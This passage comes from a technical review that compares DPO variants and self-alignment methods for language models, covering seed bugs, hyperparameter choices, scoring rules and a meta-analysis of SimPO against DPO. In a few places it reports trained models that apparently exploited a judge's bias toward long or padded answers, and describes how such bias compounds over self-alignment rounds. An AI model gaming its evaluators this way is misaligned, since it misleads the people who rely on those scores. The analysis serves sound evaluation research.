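Comparing each variant separately with DPO ignores much of the information in the table. An analysis of variance tests whether the averages differ by more than variation between seeds would explain. The analysis here excludes SimPO and AlphaPO, the two clear outliers. If the other 18 methods had the same true average, their five-run averages would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, but the actual standard deviation is 2.4. The ratio of the two variances is 5.1, and chance alone would produce a ratio this large less than once in 10,000 experiments.

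So the methods seem to differ on this test by more than the one point Li attributes to the loss. But the table isn't enough to identify with confidence which ones beat DPO. Each variant also ran at only one setting, so the effect of the loss can't be separated from the effect of its settings.

Li grouped the variants by features such as whether they use a reference model, and found no pattern. Grouping them by whether they have a term that directly keeps the better answer probable looks more promising, since four of the six best variants have one. ORPO and CPO add an SFT term, DPOP penalizes any drop in the better answer's probability, and Cal-DPO ties that answer's log-ratio to a positive target. Plain SFT on the same model averaged 54.4%, above all twenty preference methods.

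This grouping is based on the results themselves, so it needs outside evidence. Meng and colleagues tested their chat-trained models on GSM8K and found that most methods lowered the score in at least one setup. They suggest that ORPO's score held up because of its SFT term.

| GSM8K score | Li, 1.5B | Mistral-7B (Base) | Mistral-7B (Instruct) | Llama-3-8B (Base) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
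| SFT | 54.4 | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
| ORPO | 53.9 | 42.2 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 |
| CPO | 51.4 | 33.1 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 |

ORPO and CPO beat DPO by 8 to 20 points in three of the four chat set-ups and trail it slightly on Mistral-7B (Instruct). In a more direct test, Meng and colleagues added an SFT term to SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the better preference labels. The GSM8K score rose from 55.7 to 64.1, although SimPO was designed to improve the length-controlled win rate on chat. Mathematics may be unusually sensitive to an SFT term, because changing one token can make a correct solution wrong.

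### SimPO at a twentieth of its usual beta

Li's settings table lists a beta of 0.1 and a margin of 0.5 for SimPO. Meng and colleagues recommend a beta between 2.0 and 2.5, and PyTorch's documentation gives 2.0 as the default for its version of the loss. A beta of 0.1 is a common default for DPO but far too small for SimPO's per-token averages.

The ratio of margin to beta is the gap in average log-probability per token that the loss tries to reach. In the settings Meng and colleagues chose, it lies between 0.12 and 0.8. In Li's it is 5, which would make the better answer's tokens typically about 150 times as probable as the worse answer's. Training almost never gets there, so the loss keeps pushing on every pair. The table shows the weight of a pair in the update as the gap grows:

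| Gap per token | Beta 0.1, margin 0.5 | Beta 2, margin 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.23 (the example pair) | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

With the recommended beta, training gives little weight to pairs the model has already learned, but with a beta of 0.1 it gives them almost as much weight as pairs the model still gets wrong. SimPO's 11.5-point deficit therefore reflects the choice of beta as much as the loss. AlphaPO, which had the second-lowest score, generalizes SimPO.

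Unsuitable settings can also make a method look too good relative to DPO. IPO beat DPO by 2.6 points when both used a beta of 0.1, but early in training, IPO with that beta behaves like DPO with a beta of 0.4. Running DPO at 0.4 would test whether IPO's lead comes from the shape of its loss or from its higher effective beta.

### Runs that ignored their seeds

During the study, Li discovered that changing the seed had no effect on many of the training runs. When training uses several processes, a PyTorch component called DistributedSampler decides the order of the examples. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torch.utils.data.distributed*, it determines each epoch's order from the sum of a seed and the epoch number, and the seed is 0 unless the user supplies one. Li's framework did not supply one. Full fine-tuning starts from fixed weights, so with the data also in the same order, every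 seed produced the same model. Three DPO runs at 1.5 billion parameters all scored exactly 51.18%.

(The sum has a side effect even when the code is correct. In a three-epoch run, seeds 42 and 43 share two of their three data orders. Li's seeds of 42, 123 and 456 are far enough apart to avoid this.)

According to the paper, the fault affected models of every size, including the 7-billion-parameter ones. But those used LoRA, so identical results from them would mean the seed wasn't changing the adapters' starting values either.

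After the repair, Li retrained five methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds each:

| Method | Original score | Average of reruns | Lowest and highest rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 54.4 | 53.9, 55.2 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.2 | 52.0, 52.5 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | 48.9, 53.2 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.1 | 48.2, 49.6 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 38.7 | 36.9, 41.1 |

The order of the methods stayed the same. All three IPO runs beat all three DPO runs, by 3.2 points on average. This is close to IPO's lead in the main experiment, so that lead is less likely to be due to chance.

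The reruns at 3 billion parameters provide much less evidence. Li writes that SimPO stays below the starting model at this size regardless of the seed, but the table lists only one SimPO score, 6.90%, the same as before the repair.

It is harder to work out what happened in the 100 runs behind the null result. According to one passage, all earlier runs of this type were identical across seeds. According to an appendix, 12 of the 20 methods had identical final losses for all five seeds because of the sampler. Yet in the main table, every method has a standard deviation of at least 0.60 points. These accounts can't all be true of the same runs, because identical models that always choose the most probable token should give essentially identical answers, and at least 12 of the standard deviations should therefore be close to zero.

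The p-values, intervals and power calculations above, including the analysis of variance, all assume that the published standard deviations are correct. The reruns suggest a smaller standard deviation for DPO. Li reports 0.61 points, but calculates it by dividing by the number of runs instead of one less; the usual formula gives 0.75. If that were the true standard deviation for both methods, five seeds could detect a difference of about 2.6 points at the corrected threshold, which is better than 7.7 but still well above one point. Publishing the 100 individual scores and the data order used in each run would resolve most of this uncertainty.

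### From last place to first

At 7 billion parameters, SimPO had the highest GSM8K score of the five methods that Li compared at both sizes. Li attributes the reversal to model size. Li trained all the 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA but used full fine-tuning for the smaller ones in the main comparison. To check whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li also tried it at 3 billion parameters, and ruled it out. But those runs don't show how the methods would rank with full fine-tuning at 7 billion.

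The scoring rule matters too. Strict scoring counts a solution as correct only if the right number follows a set marker, whereas flexible scoring takes the last number in the answer. (XTuner, a training toolkit, implements the same two rules.)

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 43.4 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
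| KTO | 51.7 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SFT | 54.7 | 76.4 | 80.3 |

With flexible scoring, SimPO drops from first place to fourth and DPO leads. Li reads SimPO's higher strict score as a sign that it learned the format best, which is only partly convincing. A solution passes the strict rule and fails the flexible one only when the model gives the right answer in the right place and then writes another number after it. This must have happened on at least 4.9% of the problems.

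Since the seeds had no effect, the 7-billion-parameter ranking also comes from only one distinct run per method. SimPO's two-point lead over DPO under strict scoring is about 1.4 standard errors, counting only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Its nine-point lead over SFT is much harder to attribute to chance.

Formatting distorts the comparison between sizes even more. The 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 62.9% with flexible scoring but 10.7% with strict scoring. After DPO, its strict score was 16.5%, far below the 51.2% of the model half its size. Li's estimate that scale adds about 50 points compares only the smallest and largest models, so it does not reflect this drop.

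The change in the order of SFT and DPO is better supported, because under both scoring rules SFT leads at 1.5 billion parameters and DPO leads at 7 billion. DPO also led in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, by Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, which compared six losses on the same data and model. It reached 93.5% on GSM8K, while the others, including SFT, scored 87% to 88%. A developer who chose SFT because of Li's small-model results could lose several points on a larger model.

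Li also reports that rankings change with the task, but the evidence is weak. Scores for the 1.5-billion-parameter models differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.54 on MATH, a harder test with 5,000 problems. A single score of 27% on that many problems has a standard error of 0.63 points, so the order on MATH may be due to chance. Training on school mathematics barely affected scores on three tests of general knowledge and common sense. No method moved the average by more than 0.3 points from the starting model, which leaves little difference between methods to rank.

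Meng and colleagues provide better evidence that the task matters, because they tested the same trained models on both chat and mathematics. On Llama-3-8B (Base), SimPO scored 3.8 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but 7.1 points lower on GSM8K.

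## Self-alignment methods

Most DPO variants train on a fixed set of preference pairs. In a self-alignment method, the model writes or judges its own training data, usually over several rounds, each starting from the model produced by the previous round. The papers on the best-known methods appeared in 2024 and reported gains of up to 16 points on AlpacaEval 2, more than almost any new loss has achieved. These gains combine the effects of the loss and the new data, which the original papers rarely separate.

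### One round of each method

| Method | Who writes the answers | Who picks the better one | What training uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated DPO | The current model | A separate reward model | DPO on best and worst |
| SPIN | The current model writes the worse answer; a dataset supplies the better one | Nobody | DPO's loss |
| SPPO | The current model | A small ranking model | A squared loss on each answer |
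| Self-rewarding | The current model | The same model | DPO on best and worst |
| Meta-rewarding | The current model | The same model | DPO on answers and on judgments |

Iterated DPO is the simplest self-alignment method. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and DPO trains the model on the best and worst answers as a preference pair. The trained model then writes the answers for the next round. The "Instruct" set-up of Meng and colleagues is a single round of this process. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) calls such pairs on-policy, meaning that the model in training or a recent version of it wrote the answers. It also notes that frequent calls to a judge add to the cost.

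Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) builds preference pairs without a judge by treating the dataset's answer to each prompt as the better one and the model's own answer as the worse one. The loss is DPO's, with the previous round's model as the reference. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model, using 50,000 prompts from UltraChat. Over four rounds, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, with 2.66 points coming from the first round and 1.32 from the second. The model was partly learning to imitate a stronger one, because OpenAI's models produced UltraChat's dialogues, which the paper treats as human data.

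If each round reached its exact optimum, the new model would be

$$\pi_{t+1}\;\propto\;\pi_t\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}}{\pi_t}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of answers in the dataset. On a log scale, each round multiplies the model's distance from the dataset by $1-1/\beta$. With beta at 2 the distance halves, so gains shrink from round to round and end when the model matches the dataset. With beta at 0.1, a common value for DPO, the factor is −9 and the ideal update overshoots badly. Real training stops well short of the optimum, which is probably why it can work at all with a small beta.

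Self-play preference optimization (SPPO) does use a judge. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, had the model write five answers to each of about 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts per round. PairRM, a ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters, compares the answers with one another, which gives each answer an estimated win rate $\hat P(y)$. Training uses the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked answers and minimizes, for each of them,

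$$\big(h(y)-\eta\,[\hat P(y)-\tfrac12]\big)^2$$

where $h(y)$ is the log-ratio to the previous round's model. Wu and colleagues set $\eta$ to 1,000, so an answer that wins 80% of its comparisons has a target log-ratio of 300. In the earlier example, training moved the log-ratios by only 2 and −8. If training stays that far from its target, it simply pushes each answer in proportion to the distance of its win rate from one half. *S-SPPO* (2026) objects that this margin is uncalibrated and adjusts it for how similar the two answers are in meaning. After three rounds of SPPO, the length-controlled win rate had risen from 17.1 to 28.5 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 22.9 to 38.8 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

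In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on its own grades of its answers. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. In each later round, a fixed chat model wrote new prompts. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt, graded every answer three times on a five-point scale, and was then trained with DPO on the best and worst. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.9% after the initial fine-tuning, 15.4% after one DPO round and 20.4% after two. Meanwhile, the average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may have helped raise the win rate. They call their results preliminary. They also used Claude 2 to decide when to stop training, so an outside model had some influence on the results.

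*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role, in which the model compares pairs of its own judgments of the same answer. In the first two rounds, DPO also trains the model on the better and worse judgments. When grades are close, the method selects the shorter answer. The four rounds raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score by about 14 points, from 25.5 to 39.4. The 25.5 was measured after fine-tuning on grading examples. Before that, the model scored 24.6 in the paper's own evaluation and 22.9 on the public leaderboard.

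### Results from later runs

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also repeated self-rewarding on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the length rule added. These are length-controlled win rates:

| Round | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 |
| 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 |

Self-rewarding worked again on a much smaller and newer model, adding 10 points. The evidence that the third role helps is weaker. After three rounds, meta-rewarding led self-rewarding by 0.6 points. Most of its final lead appeared in round 4, when neither method trained the judging skill and the two used different settings for the length rule. On Arena-Hard, meta-rewarding finished at 29.1 and self-rewarding at 27.3, with 95% confidence intervals of about two points either way.

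*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports "limited performance improvement" when Mistral-7B graded its own answers, and suggests that weak models may not judge reliably enough. The rival method raised the length-controlled win rate from 10.8 to 25.0. The original self-rewarding experiment used a model ten times as large, so the limited improvement narrows the range of models for which self-rewarding works well but doesn't contradict the original result.

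SPIN has also worked on at least one very different task, writing spreadsheet formulas. In *FormulaSPIN* (2026), exact matches on an unfamiliar test set rose from 63.4% to 69.1% over four rounds, then levelled off. By the end, 76% of the formulas that the model wrote for training matched the reference exactly. When the model's formula and the reference are identical, the margin between them is always zero, so the model learns nothing from the pair. *SPACE* (2025) and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026), which propose replacements for SPIN, both describe its training as unstable across rounds.

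None of these studies repeats an original experiment with the original model and data. The SPPO paper comes closest to a direct replication. Wu and colleagues ran three rounds of iterated DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct, following a recipe by the company Snorkel, and also tested the model that Snorkel had released. Their own model scored 22.3 and Snorkel's scored 26.4. SPPO therefore beat their iterated DPO model by 6.2 points and Snorkel's by 2.1, and the smaller lead is about one standard error of the difference between two such scores.

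### Methods that drift apart

With a fixed dataset, two losses at least learn from the same pairs. Self-alignment methods share their data only in the first round, when the same starting model writes all the answers. The SPPO paper gives the length-controlled win rates for each round on Mistral-7B-Instruct:

| Round | SPPO | Iterated DPO | Iterated IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
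| 2 | 26.9 | 24.2 | 21.1 |
| 3 | 28.5 | 22.3 | 20.1 |

(The paper's text credits IPO with 25.45, a score that does not appear in its table.)

After the first round, SPPO led DPO by one point, well within the noise. From then on, each method trained on answers from its own previous version, and the lead grew to 6.2 points. SPPO's loss may have a benefit that builds up over time. But seed variance could also have made DPO's first round slightly worse, which would have given it worse training data for the second. A single sequence of runs can't distinguish these explanations.

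Different data can easily produce differences of this kind. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) trained the same Llama-3.1-8B model with DPO separately on each of five public datasets, keeping all training settings the same. The average score over 14 benchmarks ranged from 50.2 to 54.0, compared with 50.1 before DPO.

Researchers can also tune the number of rounds. In the table, SPPO did best after three rounds, DPO after two and IPO after one. A paper that stopped after one round would have reported a near tie. *SPACE* points out that existing methods fix the number in advance, which can waste computation or end training too early. Picking the best of several rounds afterwards gives a method extra chances at a high score, just as trying more values of beta does.

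### How a small error grows over three rounds

Suppose that a judge slightly favours padded answers, although padding makes them no better. Its score for a padded answer is 0.069 too high. By the Bradley–Terry formula, it then picks the padded one of two equally good answers 51.7% of the time, an error too small for anyone to notice by reading examples. At DPO's exact solution with beta at 0.1, one round multiplies the odds of a padded answer by

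$$\exp(0.069/0.1)\approx 2$$

If 20% of the model's answers were padded at the start, the odds go from 1:4 to 1:2, and the share rises to 33%.

If the reference model stays fixed at the starting model, the exact solution is the same in every round and the error stops growing. SPIN and SPPO instead make the latest model the new reference, so the odds double again each round. If the model judges itself, its bias may also grow. The last row assumes that the odds double in the first round, triple in the second and quadruple in the third.

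| Share of padded answers | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference model | 20% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Updated reference model | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Updated reference, growing bias | 20% | 33% | 60% | 86% |

A bias can grow from one round of self-alignment to the next. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the model preferred the judgment with the higher grade 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers from better ones.

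An outside judge also has biases. Wu and colleagues used PairRM both to label their training data and to choose their settings. PairRM ranked the third-round IPO model above the third-round SPPO model, but the IPO model scored 8.5 points lower on AlpacaEval 2. Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO had learned to exploit PairRM's bias toward long answers.

Even random labelling mistakes can have lasting effects. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) ran a controlled test with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. A larger reward model, standing in for the true preferences, labelled the data and scored the results. For iterated DPO, they trained a separate preference model on the same pairs that offline DPO used, then ran three rounds with a third of the prompts in each. They repeated the experiment with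 some labels flipped at random. The scores average the win rates against the starting model's answers and against the dataset's better answers.

| Method | No flipped labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Iterated DPO, round 1 | 41.2 | 40.9 | 19.3 |
| Iterated DPO, round 2 | 61.8 | 44.2 | 12.8 |
| Iterated DPO, round 3 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

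With clean labels, iterated DPO overtakes offline DPO only in the last round. With 45% of labels flipped, each extra round makes the model worse, and the final model beats the starting model on only 17% of prompts. The flips were random, but the preference model learned particular mistakes from them and repeated them in every round. Real labels are probably less noisy than that. Djuhera and colleagues found that an independent reward model agreed with the recorded preference in 70% to 80% of pairs in four of their five datasets, and some of the disagreements must be the reward model's errors.

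Further rounds can also repair errors. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that a single self-rewarding update can fail when the starting model is poor, and that with more rounds the result depends less on that model. The proof uses the model's own log-probability for an answer as the reward, so it doesn't cover a model that is prompted to grade answers, as in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues.

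### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A fair comparison gives every method the same prompts, the same total number of generated answers, the same judge and the same amount of computation, including the time spent generating and scoring answers. The original papers usually match only some of these. Chen and colleagues compared SPIN with a released DPO model trained on 62,000 pairs, while SPIN generated 200,000 pairs over four rounds, though it had already matched the DPO model after its first 50,000. Meta-rewarding generated 140,000 answers and graded each 11 times, or about 1.5 million judgments. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, iterated DPO took 2.67 hours and offline DPO took 0.92, so almost three offline runs at different settings would have fit in the same time.

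Two existing experiments had closely matched setups. SPPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct used about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts spread over three rounds, with five answers to each prompt and PairRM as the judge. Meng and colleagues used the same starting model, prompts, number of answers and judge for ordinary DPO, but generated all the answers before training. Their DPO model scored 40.3 and the SPPO model 38.8. The starting model also scored higher in Meng and colleagues' evaluation, at 26.0 against 22.9, so one round of DPO gained 14.3 points and three rounds of SPPO gained 15.9. The two groups tuned and tested their models separately, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little evidence that the extra rounds or the new loss added much.

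### Fresh data or a better loss

Defenders of these methods can reply that the gain comes from fresh data, so comparing the losses can't explain it. The model's new answers contain its current mistakes, while a fixed dataset may show it mistakes it no longer makes. SPIN provides some support for this, since Chen and colleagues found that training longer on the first round's data never reached the second round's score.

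Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied how often the model generating the training answers was updated to the latest version. Offline training used answers from the starting model throughout, while online training used new answers at every step. They also tested GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, with newly generated answers. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled.

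| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, writer updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Switching from offline to online DPO added 5 points on mathematics and 23 to 30 on chat. Switching from DPO to GRPO changed scores much less, and GRPO scored higher on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge. On mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues also tried adding an SFT term, training on every pairing of right and wrong answers, and combining the DPO and GRPO losses, but none of these made a substantial difference. Online training on chat prompts alone improved chat performance but lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0.

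The online runs had more data as well as fresher data. The chat experiments used 1,000 prompts, and training ran for up to 1,500 steps, with 32 steps per full pass. An online run could therefore train on about 47 new sets of answers to each prompt, while an offline run had only one. Some of the 23 to 30 points may come from the larger number of judged answers.

A study of protein models separates the two better. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) ran online and offline DPO with five seeds each and the same number of scoring calls, so extra labels can't explain a difference between them. The difference was negligible at 100 calls but substantial at 500. At 1,000 calls, online DPO reached 0.71 on a measure of structural similarity where 1 is a perfect match, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57. The result covers only one protein, and the task is very different from chat.

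Zhang and colleagues instead credit part of the gain to the separate preference model, which judged new answers more accurately than a DPO-trained model did. Their method, DP3O, trains offline on the preference model's estimated probabilities instead of plain labels. It scored 68.0 in the test without flipped labels, which closes half the gap between offline DPO (63.3) and iterated DPO (72.7) without generating new answers. The benefit is smaller outside that controlled setting. On Llama-3-8B, DP3O beat DPO by 1.1 points on AlpacaEval 2. The DPO, CPO and SLiC-HF scores in that comparison match the SimPO paper's main table, including its probable mix-up of CPO and SLiC-HF.

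Fresh answers also help only if the judge can assess them reliably. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a weak language model to label pairs for a stronger one, and offline training consistently beat online training. The paper's explanation is that the offline answers resembled those the weak judge was trained on, while the online answers moved away from them.

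If the judge is reliable, the defenders are probably right about most of the gain. But their reply weakens the case for any particular self-alignment loss, because plain DPO can use fresh data too. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) observes that many papers in favour of online training still recommend DPO in an online or iterated form. It also argues that better offline losses might narrow the gap. To show that a new self-alignment loss adds something, a paper would have to compare it with iterated DPO on the same schedule, with the same judge and as much tuning, and repeat all the rounds with several seeds.

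## Combining results across papers with meta-analysis

Most experiments on DPO variants are too small to detect a difference of a few points. Small trials in medicine and psychology have long had the same problem, so researchers there often combine results statistically. Baltes and Ralph (2024), in *Teaching Literature Reviewing for Software Engineering Research*, define a meta-analysis as a statistical combination of quantitative studies with the same independent and dependent variables, which gives one overall estimate of the effect. The arithmetic also works for benchmark scores, but some assumptions of meta-analysis fit the DPO literature badly.

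### From counting wins to weighting them

Vote counting, the simplest way to sum up a literature, means counting how many papers favour each method. Baltes and Ralph consider it invalid because it gives a small, careless study the same weight as a large, careful one. It also ignores the size of each difference, and it can miss an effect that is clear in the combined data of several studies but not significant in any one of them.

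A meta-analysis starts from an effect size for each comparison. For two methods tested on the same benchmark, the natural choice is the difference in points, but the same difference can represent a larger or smaller effect depending on how high the scores are. SimPO led DPO by 4.4 points on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 3.8 on Llama-3-8B (Base), but its lead in log-odds was larger on Base (0.24 versus 0.18) because the Base models' win rates were much lower.

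When studies measure outcomes on different scales, researchers usually divide the difference by a standard deviation. The result is Cohen's d, and a version with a small-sample correction is Hedges' g:

$$g=\left(1-\frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}\right)\frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_2}{s}$$

In a psychology experiment, $s$ describes how much people differ. For a benchmark, there are at least two choices of $s$: the standard deviation between seeds and the standard deviation between single questions. ORPO's 4.12-point lead over DPO in the twenty-method experiment was 2.48 standard deviations between seeds, or 2.24 after the correction, which a psychologist would call enormous. The standard deviation between single questions is about 50 points when half the answers are right. Dividing the same lead by that gives 0.08, which a psychologist would call negligible. Standardized effects from different AI papers are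 therefore comparable only if they all use the same kind of standard deviation. Percentage points avoid this problem as long as the benchmark and the judge stay the same.

Each effect size $y_i$ also needs a variance $v_i$, the square of its standard error. The standard average weights each result by the inverse of its variance:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{v_i},\qquad \hat\mu=\frac{\sum w_i y_i}{\sum w_i},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat\mu)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum w_i}}$$

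In a fixed-effect meta-analysis, a result with half the standard error of another gets four times the weight. The model assumes that every study estimates the same true effect and that the results differ only by chance.

### SimPO and DPO in six set-ups

SimPO is a good test case because Meng and colleagues, who invented it, compared it with DPO in four set-ups, and Gorbatovski and colleagues later did so in two more, all with length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The standard errors that Meng and colleagues report, however, are almost certainly for the raw win rate rather than the length-controlled one. They give 1.0 for a model with a raw rate of 12.5%. Gorbatovski and colleagues, who report standard errors for both rates, give 0.99 for a raw rate of 11.8% and only 0.58 for the same model's length-controlled rate.

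The table uses raw-rate errors for all six comparisons so that their precision is comparable, and it treats the errors of the two scores in each comparison as independent. Using each paper's printed errors instead would greatly exaggerate the precision of the later experiments relative to the earlier ones. The 3-billion-parameter model alone would receive 47% of the weight, and the fixed-effect average would be 1.4 points.

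| Starting model | SimPO's lead | Standard error | Fixed-effect weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (Base) | 6.4 | 1.6 | 19% |
| Mistral-7B (Instruct) | 5.3 | 1.9 | 13% |
| Llama-3-8B (Base) | 3.8 | 1.6 | 17% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4.4 | 2.0 | 12% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Gorbatovski and colleagues) | −0.9 | 1.4 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Gorbatovski and colleagues) | 0.8 | 1.8 | 14% |

The leads of 6.4, 5.3 and 4.4 points average 5.5. Adding the fourth set-up from the SimPO paper lowers the average to 5.0, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 6.7. Those four set-ups alone would be strong evidence for SimPO. With all six set-ups, the average is 3.0, with an interval from 1.6 to 4.3. The average is still clearly above zero, and the interval is narrower because there are more data.

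The narrow interval is misleading, because the six results disagree by more than their standard errors allow. Cochran's Q measures the disagreement:

$$Q=\sum w_i\,(y_i-\hat\mu)^2$$

If all $k$ studies shared one true effect, Q would average about $k-1$, which is 5 here. The observed Q is 16.3, and chance would produce a value that high less than 1% of the time, so the fixed-effect model doesn't fit.

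### When the true effect varies

The random-effects model allows each study to have its own true effect, drawn from a distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. This between-study variance represents heterogeneity, meaning real differences that would remain even if every study were infinitely large. DerSimonian and Laird's widely used method estimates it from the excess in Q:

$$\hat\tau^2=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum w_i-\sum w_i^2/\sum w_i}\right)$$

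The new weights are $1/(v_i+\hat\tau^2)$. For the six set-ups, $\hat\tau$ is 2.5 points, larger than any of the standard errors, so the weights become nearly equal, between 15% and 19%. The average is now 3.2 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 5.7.

That interval describes the average over all set-ups. Someone about to train a new model wants to know what the true effect might be in one new set-up, which is the job of the prediction interval:

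$$\hat\mu\;\pm\;t_{k-2}\,\sqrt{\hat\tau^2+\mathrm{SE}(\hat\mu)^2}$$

The multiplier $t_{k-2}$ comes from the t-distribution and is 2.78 for six studies, which gives an interval from −4.6 to 11.1 points. So the data are consistent with SimPO having a clear advantage on average but scoring several points worse on the next model. A paper that reported only the average would omit this range, which is what a practitioner most needs to know.

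Many meta-analyses summarize heterogeneity with $I^2$, the share of the observed variation that exceeds what sampling error would produce:

$$I^2=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q}\right)$$

$I^2$ is 69% for the six set-ups. Because it is a share of the total variation, it depends on the studies' precision as well as their disagreement. In the other paper, length-controlled standard errors are about 40% smaller than raw ones. Using those length-controlled errors, and shrinking the SimPO paper's errors by 40%, raises $I^2$ to 90% but $\hat\tau$ only from 2.5 to 3.0 points. A larger test set would also raise $I^2$ without any change in how the methods behave. The estimate of $\tau$ is easier to interpret because it is in points, but it is imprecise with only six results, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 6.6.

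High heterogeneity can also mean that the average effect is far from the effect in any one set-up. When Meng and colleagues added length normalization to DPO, the length-controlled win rate rose by 5.9 points on Mistral-7B (Base) and fell by 5.1 points on Mistral-7B (Instruct). Someone who saw only the average gain of 0.4 points would conclude that the change does almost nothing. Meng and colleagues point to a plausible cause in the training data. The Base pairs have a strong length bias, while the better and worse answers in the Instruct pairs have similar lengths. If that explanation is right, a developer deciding whether to add length normalization should look at the answer lengths in the training data and ignore the average.

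### Adding variation between seeds

The standard errors so far leave out seed variance. If the standard deviation between seeds is $s$ for both methods, the variance of their difference becomes

$$v_i'=v_i+2s^2$$

Nobody seems to have measured $s$ for AlpacaEval win rates, so the table uses assumed values of 0, 1 and 2 points. The highest is a little below the 2.27 points from the five-seed DPO experiment on GSM8K.

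| Assumed $s$ | Fixed-effect average | $I^2$ | $\hat\tau$ | Random-effects average | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 (1.6 to 4.3) | 69% | 2.5 | 3.2 (0.8 to 5.7) | −4.6 to 11.1 |
| 1 | 3.1 (1.4 to 4.9) | 43% | 1.9 | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.6) | −3.0 to 9.5 |
| 2 | 3.2 (0.6 to 5.9) | 0% | 0 | 3.2 (0.6 to 5.9) | −0.5 to 7.0 |

The fixed-effect interval doubles in width. The random-effects interval hardly changes, because that model had already widened it to account for the scatter among the six results. With no seed variance, all of that scatter counts as real differences between set-ups, but luck in the training runs is enough to explain all of it if the seed standard deviation is 2 points.

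The prediction interval therefore gets narrower as the assumed noise grows. It is an interval for the true effect in a new set-up, the difference that would remain after averaging over many seeds. In all three cases, the result of one new pair of runs could fall 9 or 10 points to either side of the average, because lower estimated heterogeneity is offset by higher assumed seed noise.

If the set-ups really differ, a developer should test both methods on the model in question, but if the scatter is luck, the average is the best guide for everyone. Published single-seed results can't show which explanation is right. Even a few repeated runs in one or two of the set-ups would help more than several new papers with one run each.

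### Six set-ups from two papers

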